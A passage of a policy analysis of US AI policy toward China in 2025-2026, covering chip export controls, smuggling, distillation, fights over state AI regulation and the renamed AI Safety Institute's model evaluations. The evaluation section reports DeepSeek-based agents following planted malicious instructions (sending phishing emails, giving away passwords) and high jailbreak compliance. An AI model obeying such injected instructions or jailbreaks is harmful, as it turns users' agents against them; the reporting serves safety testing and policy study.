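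Critics thought the sales could undo much of what the controls had achieved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could use the chips to train better models and build data centers abroad that compete with American ones. By Sacks's own measure, the United States would then gain chip sales but might lose cloud customers.

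*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors not to expect revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

### Chinese computing power under the controls

The best evidence that the controls worked is China's small supply of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. Its assumptions were deliberately generous to Huawei. For example, it assumed that Huawei's 2025 production would be twice the highest public estimate. The percentage would fall even as Huawei's output grew, because Nvidia was increasing the number and quality of its chips faster.

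A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of what limits Huawei's output of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expected Chinese memory production to narrow that gap to 11 times by 2028. But by then Nvidia would also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, so its total output of computing power would be roughly 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

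SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a much higher estimate, that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced production lines for them. SemiAnalysis was counting processors, while Epoch AI was looking at the memory they need, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. If both are right, the December 2024 restrictions on memory may have done more to limit Huawei than any rule about processors. The memory restrictions would become much weaker once Chinese companies learned to make good memory.

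None of this shows how many chips China would have made without the controls. Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, and the loss of Nvidia's products gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who said tighter restrictions could encourage more innovation in China. The experts had an obvious interest in discouraging the restrictions, but the effect they described is plausible. Controls can reduce China's computing power for several years and still help create a competitor that sells chips to the rest of the world.

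Developers have begun to move some of their work to Chinese chips. It is easier to switch chips for running a finished model than for training one, because a training run may keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chips were already running popular models and beginning to power training.

It is less certain how much training is done on Chinese chips. The food delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 of them. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim and whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei hardware. Chinese companies have a political reason to exaggerate their use of domestic chips and a legal reason not to disclose any use of restricted American ones.

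### Smuggling, rented chips and copied answers

Chinese developers could also obtain American computing power without a licence. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. Even its upper end was well below the three million H200s that critics of legal sales envisioned.

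Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were bringing in computers that contained them (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). One of the customers under investigation is Megaspeed, based in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after getting the impression that it did not want some of its equipment inspected. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a customer that diverted chips.

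The episode undermines Sacks's claim that officials could prevent smuggling by counting servers. Counting works only if the owner lets inspectors in and somebody acts on what they find. Nvidia has since developed software that reports where its chips are.

Senators also asked about licence applications in which Nvidia had played down the risk of Chinese military use. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang defended the company's argument that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Lutnick had defended chip sales on the grounds that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology. Both claims could be true if the military avoided American chips while private companies relied on them. But the military can use models that private companies train, so its avoiding American chips would offer less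 reassurance than Huang suggested.

Chinese developers could also get around the original controls by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore and training models on them over the internet. Because no chip entered China, the controls did not clearly apply. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

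Estimates of Chinese chip production leave out rented computing power, so they understate what Chinese developers have been able to use. The new rule should reduce the rented supply, but it may also lead foreign data center owners who want to keep their Chinese customers to look for Chinese hardware.

Chip controls do even less about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Developers everywhere use distillation, and it is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use in building competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice.

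An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls can work as intended and still fail to preserve the American lead in models, because distillation takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently. The government also has reason to prefer this explanation, since it avoids crediting Chinese engineers or admitting gaps in the chip rules.

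It is also unclear whether the United States and China are competing to build the most powerful model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a practical tool and were not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, opening remarks). That matches Luong's account. A shortage of chips would still limit how widely Chinese companies could use AI, but factories and hospitals often need only modest models.

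### Congress turns toward denial

By December 2026 Congress was close to taking some of these decisions away from the president. Three bills on chips had entered the annual defense bill in July, when Beijing denounced them, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. They would work as follows:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and would also cover remote access.
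- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the measures, and on December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to Faisal. Attaching the measures to the defense bill makes a veto less likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wanted the bill's military spending and would have to sign almost anything in it.

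Scott defended the restrictions in the same terms that Trump's officials had used to defend sales. When he opened the hearing with Huang, he said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He wanted to preserve American "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also used the race to argue against the administration. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington could not claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China.

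Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, relied less on the idea of an AI race. She said in her opening statement that, whatever Americans thought about regulating AI, she had not come across any who would let the Chinese military use American AI technology against them. Her argument is about preventing that specific harm, and it would hold even if the United States were years ahead.

### Trade, lobbying and money

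Officials used the race to justify both denying chips and selling them, so the race cannot explain why they chose one or the other at a given time. Trade bargaining explains some of the timing better. The H20 ban came during the tariff conflict of April 2025, and its reversal followed talks in which the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Lutnick linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip.

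In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. That autumn, after China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which the United States gave up this control too, suspending it for a year. When Trump met Xi again in September 2026, some Democrats expected further concessions and pressed him on chip controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

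Bargaining with China does not explain the Gulf deals or the end of the Diffusion Rule, though, since neither was a concession to Beijing. Trump also kept Blackwell chips out of China, although they would have been his most valuable offer. He seems to have limited what he would trade, and the most obvious reason is that he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

Nvidia's lobbying fits more of the record. The company opposed the Diffusion Rule, wanted to sell in the Gulf and argued for selling the H20 and H200 to China. Huang met Trump shortly before the July reversal. In 2025 Nvidia also helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's Republican sponsor, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The White House also opposed the bill,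 but its H200 rule a month later included a milder version, requiring that exports not delay American orders.

The relationship remained close when Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He told senators that he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump called him twice while he was out of office, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The board reinstated him after 11 days.

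But Nvidia did not always get its way. Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in April 2025, and the H20 ban still followed days later. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House in 2026 to remove or soften the chip measures in the defense bill. The measures survived. The scandal over Huang strengthened their supporters, but it cannot have prompted the measures, which were in the bill four months before he resigned.

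Government revenue is the weakest of the three explanations. If Nvidia had sold $10 billion of H20s in a year, a 15 percent share would have raised $1.5 billion, while the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. Trump clearly liked announcing a payment, and raising the share to 25 percent for the H200 may have made that sale easier to defend. But he dropped the Diffusion Rule without asking for a share of the sales it would have prevented, and he charged nothing for the chips that went to the Gulf.

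## The race as an argument against regulation at home

Officials cited the race with China on both sides of the debate over chip exports, but at home they used it mostly to argue against limits on AI companies. They reasoned that regulation would slow American developers while China kept going, giving China the lead.

Each step of the argument depends on a premise that may be false. The rules must delay developers enough to affect the race, which a form that takes a day to fill in would not do. Chinese developers must not face similar delays. The American lead must be short enough for the delay to erase it. Even then, a government should drop the rules only if losing the lead would harm people more than the rules would protect them.

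The kind of delay also matters. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and a rule adds a month of testing before each release. If developers work on the next model during the tests, the lead falls to six months and stays there. A rule that slowed research by 10 percent would instead reduce the lead by about 1.2 months every year, eliminating it in about six years.

In May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Vice President JD Vance had made a similar argument in Paris three months earlier.

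Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows that Cruz drew his evidence at the hearing mainly from Europe. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American economy was now more than 50 percent larger, which he credited to technology and shale drilling. But shale drilling has nothing to do with digital rules, and Europe's record cannot show whether regulation would let China overtake the United States. Cruz also wanted to copy a 1998 law that he described as a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. That law initially lasted three years and left states free to regulate online businesses in other ways.

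Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to "win against China", but she called for an AI standards bill as part of moving faster. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had embraced regulation at a Senate hearing two years earlier, said requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous".

### The Senate rejects a moratorium

Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said a patchwork of state and local laws was making it harder for American companies to compete with China (PBS, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz's committee then tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money (Reason, *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

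The moratorium's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that it would block state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. Cruz offered her a five-year moratorium with exemptions for some laws, but the deal collapsed. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority, after complaining that China and California's governor, among others, "hated the moratorium" (Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*).

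Few senators seem to have thought the race was reason enough to suspend state protections before Congress had replaced them. But the vote does not mean that 99 senators rejected the race as a goal. Cantwell said the result would allow Congress to write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

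### Federal money and the December order

Three weeks later, the Action Plan revived the idea of using federal money against state rules. It told agencies that fund AI to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The R Street Institute noted that this was consistent with the moratorium's approach. An agency could limit funding without showing that a state's rule had slowed any developer or helped China.

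Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and makes it federal policy to sustain dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". His January order had set dominance as the goal without specifying how much regulation was compatible with it. Under the December order, a strict state law would conflict with federal policy even if it helped American companies stay ahead, for instance by making foreign customers trust them more.

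Besides the task force and the broadband penalties, Trump gave officials several other ways to put pressure on states:

- Agencies could explore making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

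The bill that Trump's advisers were to draft could not override state laws on child safety, which met one of Blackburn's objections. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful answers or that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information, whether or not those laws delayed developers. The order did not require the department to estimate how much delay any law caused.

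### What came of the order in 2026

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum that quoted Trump's language on dominance (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts expected slow progress because Commerce would have to refer a law, the task force would have to sue, and a judge would have to block the law (*Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*).

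On April 24, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. This appears to be its first attempt since the order to strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Colorado law, the only state law that Trump's order singled out, requires companies to take steps against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending.

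ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, even though Trump had warned them not to six months earlier.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill on June 4 that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would in return require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

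By early December, Congress had not passed a federal standard. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected differing state laws to remain after the change in control but thought it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Abiri's case against deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument that the AI race justifies deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says its supporters believe a country should give up safety rules for speed and "win first, tidy up later". Abiri accepts national security as the goal but thinks deregulation could achieve it only if the country's lead lasted, rules slowed developers substantially, and the benefits of being first outweighed the new dangers.

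He argues that leads in AI do not last. In January 2024, the best American model scored 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. By February 2025, the difference was 1.7 percent. During 2024, the gap on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6. China narrowed these gaps with about a tenth of America's AI computing power.

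These figures may exaggerate how far China caught up, because scores converge once the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly. A country whose advances spread quickly can also stay ahead if it keeps making new ones.

Abiri draws largely on other industries to show that rules need not cause much delay. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision and authorized them 40 percent faster than usual. After reforms that included fees from drug companies, the median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose explanation of Europe's technology gap is a good answer to Cruz. She attributes the gap more to fragmented capital markets, bankruptcy laws and immigration rules than to digital regulation.

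The evidence shows that well-designed rules can cause less delay, but not that they cause none. A ten-month review would be a long time in AI. One survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation is about investors in digital assets. He acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

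He thinks deregulation harms the country that tries it mainly because dangerous abilities spread along with useful ones. If an American company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, hostile groups may soon have one like it, and Americans will face them with fewer protections. He expects fake media and cyberattacks to be the most immediate threats, followed by biological weapons and perhaps eventually AGI that nobody can control. The "mutually assured deregulation" of his title refers to countries dropping their rules to keep up with each other, which would make them all less safe.

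This reasoning works best for dangers that come from American models. An American rule on labeling AI images would not bind a foreign propagandist using a Chinese open-weight model. The Trump administration has also not given up safety rules as completely as Abiri's term suggests. Its Action Plan called for mandatory screening of orders for genetic material, one of the protections he wants.

### The case for light rules

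In June 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the United States could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). With a lead that short, even a modest delay could matter. For example, if American companies were six months ahead in finding software flaws, they could fix many of them before Chinese hackers had equally good tools.

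Sacks and Abiri agree that the lead is short, but they disagree about how much a few months matter. That probably depends on how the country uses the time. Six months would make Americans safer if used to repair software, but might not if used to sell more chatbots.

The R Street Institute gives a broader defense of light regulation. It credits "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new products without asking first, with making American digital companies dominant. It also warns that more than 1,000 AI measures were pending across the country in July 2025. A large company can hire lawyers to help it comply with them all, but a ten-person startup may not be able to. The institute still accepts some safety requirements for frontier models as part of a national law. It criticized the Action Plan's provisions on ideological bias as unnecessary regulation.

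The cost to startups is a good reason to have one set of rules instead of 50, but it doesn't determine how strict Congress should make them. That reason would apply even if China had no AI industry.

### China also regulates AI

In January 2025, Sacks wrote that Biden's safety order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." But China had introduced binding rules on generative AI in July 2023. Companies offering such services to the public must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months, which is the lower end of Sacks's estimate of the American lead.

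China's rules are less strict than officials first proposed, because Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Most leading models later passed review within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks this lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Much of the regulation also serves censorship, so it may do little to prevent a model from helping with a cyberattack.

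Still, Chinese models closed most of the gap on Abiri's measures while these rules were in force. They might have advanced faster without the rules, but the rules did not stop them from catching up. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网. Although this is only a promise of legislation, it weakens the assumption that only American companies would face new rules.

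### Would Trump have deregulated anyway?

Several of the Trump administration's reasons for deregulating AI did not depend on China. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Cruz also blamed its defeat on people who wanted states to "mandate woke AI".

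The Colorado case is the best evidence for this explanation. The Justice Department's announcement (2026) quoted one official on "America's success in the AI race", and another official attacked the law as "woke DEI ideology". But its legal claim did not depend on how close China was in AI. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended racial or sexual disparities while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity.

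The race may have mattered more to the attempt to override state AI laws. Republicans have often defended states' right to make their own laws, and competition with a foreign rival gave them a reason to make an exception, though seventeen Republican governors still opposed the override.

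## What happened to the AI Safety Institute

Trump's officials had to go through courts, agencies or Congress to weaken state AI laws. They had more control over the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a federal office that tested AI models and had no regulatory power. Biden's officials announced the institute in November 2023, two days after he signed his executive order on AI safety, and put it inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first full year, so it had a small staff and depended on companies' cooperation.

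OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave the institute access to the companies' major models before and after release. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, though no law required either company to take part.

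In October 2024, Biden's memorandum NSM-25 made AISI the government's main contact with developers on testing. The institute was to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy" (what a model might do without human direction). It was also to advise developers on harms to individuals and their rights, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people.

### A new name and a new list of tasks

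The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025. Later that month, news organizations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires because the institute was new. NIST's actual cuts were much smaller.

In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with outside researchers who worked with the institute. In the new version, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted, and dropped work on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It told partners to give priority to reducing ideological bias, "to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", words that closely follow Trump's January order on dominance. Most of the changes reflect Trump's complaint about bias in that order more than any concern about China, although one group was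 now to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made national security the main purpose of its testing. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never been able to limit anyone, because its tests and guidelines were voluntary.

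The two sets of tasks compare as follows.

| Task | AISI under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contact for AI developers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Voluntary agreements and model testing | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Joint work with defense, energy and intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept, with a condition |
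| System autonomy | Yes | Not on the list | Dropped |
| Harms to individuals and their rights | Guidance for developers | Not on the list | Dropped |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Mainly security | Narrowed |
| Backdoors and covert influence in adversaries' models | Not on the list | Yes | Added |
| Rivals' capabilities, use of foreign AI and the state of competition | Not on the list | Yes | Added |
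| Work abroad | Shared testing methods with other countries' institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign rules and seeking "dominance" in standards | Replaced |

A month later, the Action Plan added censorship to what CAISI should look for in Chinese models.

The word "demonstrable" may matter as much as any of the deletions. Testers often look for a danger before anyone has demonstrated it. They can check today whether a model gives correct instructions for making a known poison, but it is much harder to show that a future model would evade its developers' control. Lutnick offered cyber, biological and chemical risks only as examples, so CAISI's staff could still study autonomy, though they no longer had instructions to do so.

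Outside observers disagreed about the change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties and from industry. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Most of the testing did continue, as MacKenzie said, but Carvao was right about the additions, which all concern rivals or foreign governments.

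### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the design. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The main findings were:

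- In software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was largest, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best.
- One American model cost 35 percent less to use than V3.1, on average, for similar performance.
- AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.
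- That same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get around safeguards. The figure for the American models was 8 percent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

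In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that its report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. This is a fair objection to how Lutnick used the study, since he had told CAISI to look for backdoors. It does not weaken the findings on hijacking and jailbreaks, which describe how easily other people could misuse the models, whatever DeepSeek intended.

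The method also limited what CAISI could find. Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI's staff ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines instead of using the company's online service. So they could not see what DeepSeek does with data that users send to it, or measure any extra filters on the service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later study done in the same way, says that tests of developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The results are still useful to the many businesses that download open models and run them much as CAISI did.

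Lutnick's summary left out that American models complied with 8 percent of openly malicious requests, a more awkward finding for the United States. They were much safer than DeepSeek's models, but a comparison between countries cannot show whether they were safe enough, because that depends on how much harm those responses could do.

### How CAISI measures the American lead

In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones, although it slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test. The model was censored most heavily in Chinese, where its answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

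In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine results from many benchmarks into one measure, its staff borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The method treats a model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

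A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and the chance rises with the model's ability. The staff found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They put ability on a scale where 400 more points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten.

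OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

The eight-month figure comes from matching V4 Pro to an older American model of similar ability, GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which guarded against choosing tests that made the Chinese model look bad. It also used private tests, whose answers were less likely to be in the models' training data. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On one mathematics test, the scores were 97 and 100. The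 size of the lead therefore depends heavily on which tests are included.

CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price. The September report had found the American model cheaper. CAISI's decision to publish a result less favorable to American companies suggests its staff were not simply producing evidence for Lutnick's claim that American AI dominates.

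CAISI (2026) was even more favorable to a Chinese developer in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability matched that of an American model released about six months earlier, and its performance on cyber tasks matched that of one released about four months earlier. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it.

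GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI warned that users who run an open model themselves can remove its safeguards, so even safeguards that test well offer limited protection.

### The June 2026 order

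The GLM-5.2 assessment also included scores for American models, some of which help explain why Trump became more interested in testing. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI noted in a review.

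Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but changed his mind hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, gives this account and calls the order he signed on June 2 a scaled-back version. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical. If Lennett is right, the objections delayed the policy without changing it much.

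In the text of Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with regulation. He also writes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and promises a cybersecurity effort that will serve both security and "global AI dominance". He gave officials 60 days to create a voluntary system with these steps:

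1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations responsible for critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defenses early.

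The vetting period comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instead summarized this as vetting models 30 days before public release. Developers can skip the process, because the order rules out any requirement for a licence or advance approval.

Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. NIST's director has only a consulting role, and the NSA decides which models qualify for review. The review covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

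Some of the order's other measures could help Americans whether or not the country stayed ahead of China. Trump called for a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and for better access to security tools for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures would be fairly easy to judge by absolute outcomes, such as how many hospitals had to close their emergency rooms after a cyberattack.

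The White House finalized the voluntary framework in early August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Trump had ordered the framework in June, before the attacks, but they gave officials another reason to finish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. Outsiders therefore had no official text they could use to check whether the government or the companies were following it.

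### More access and little money

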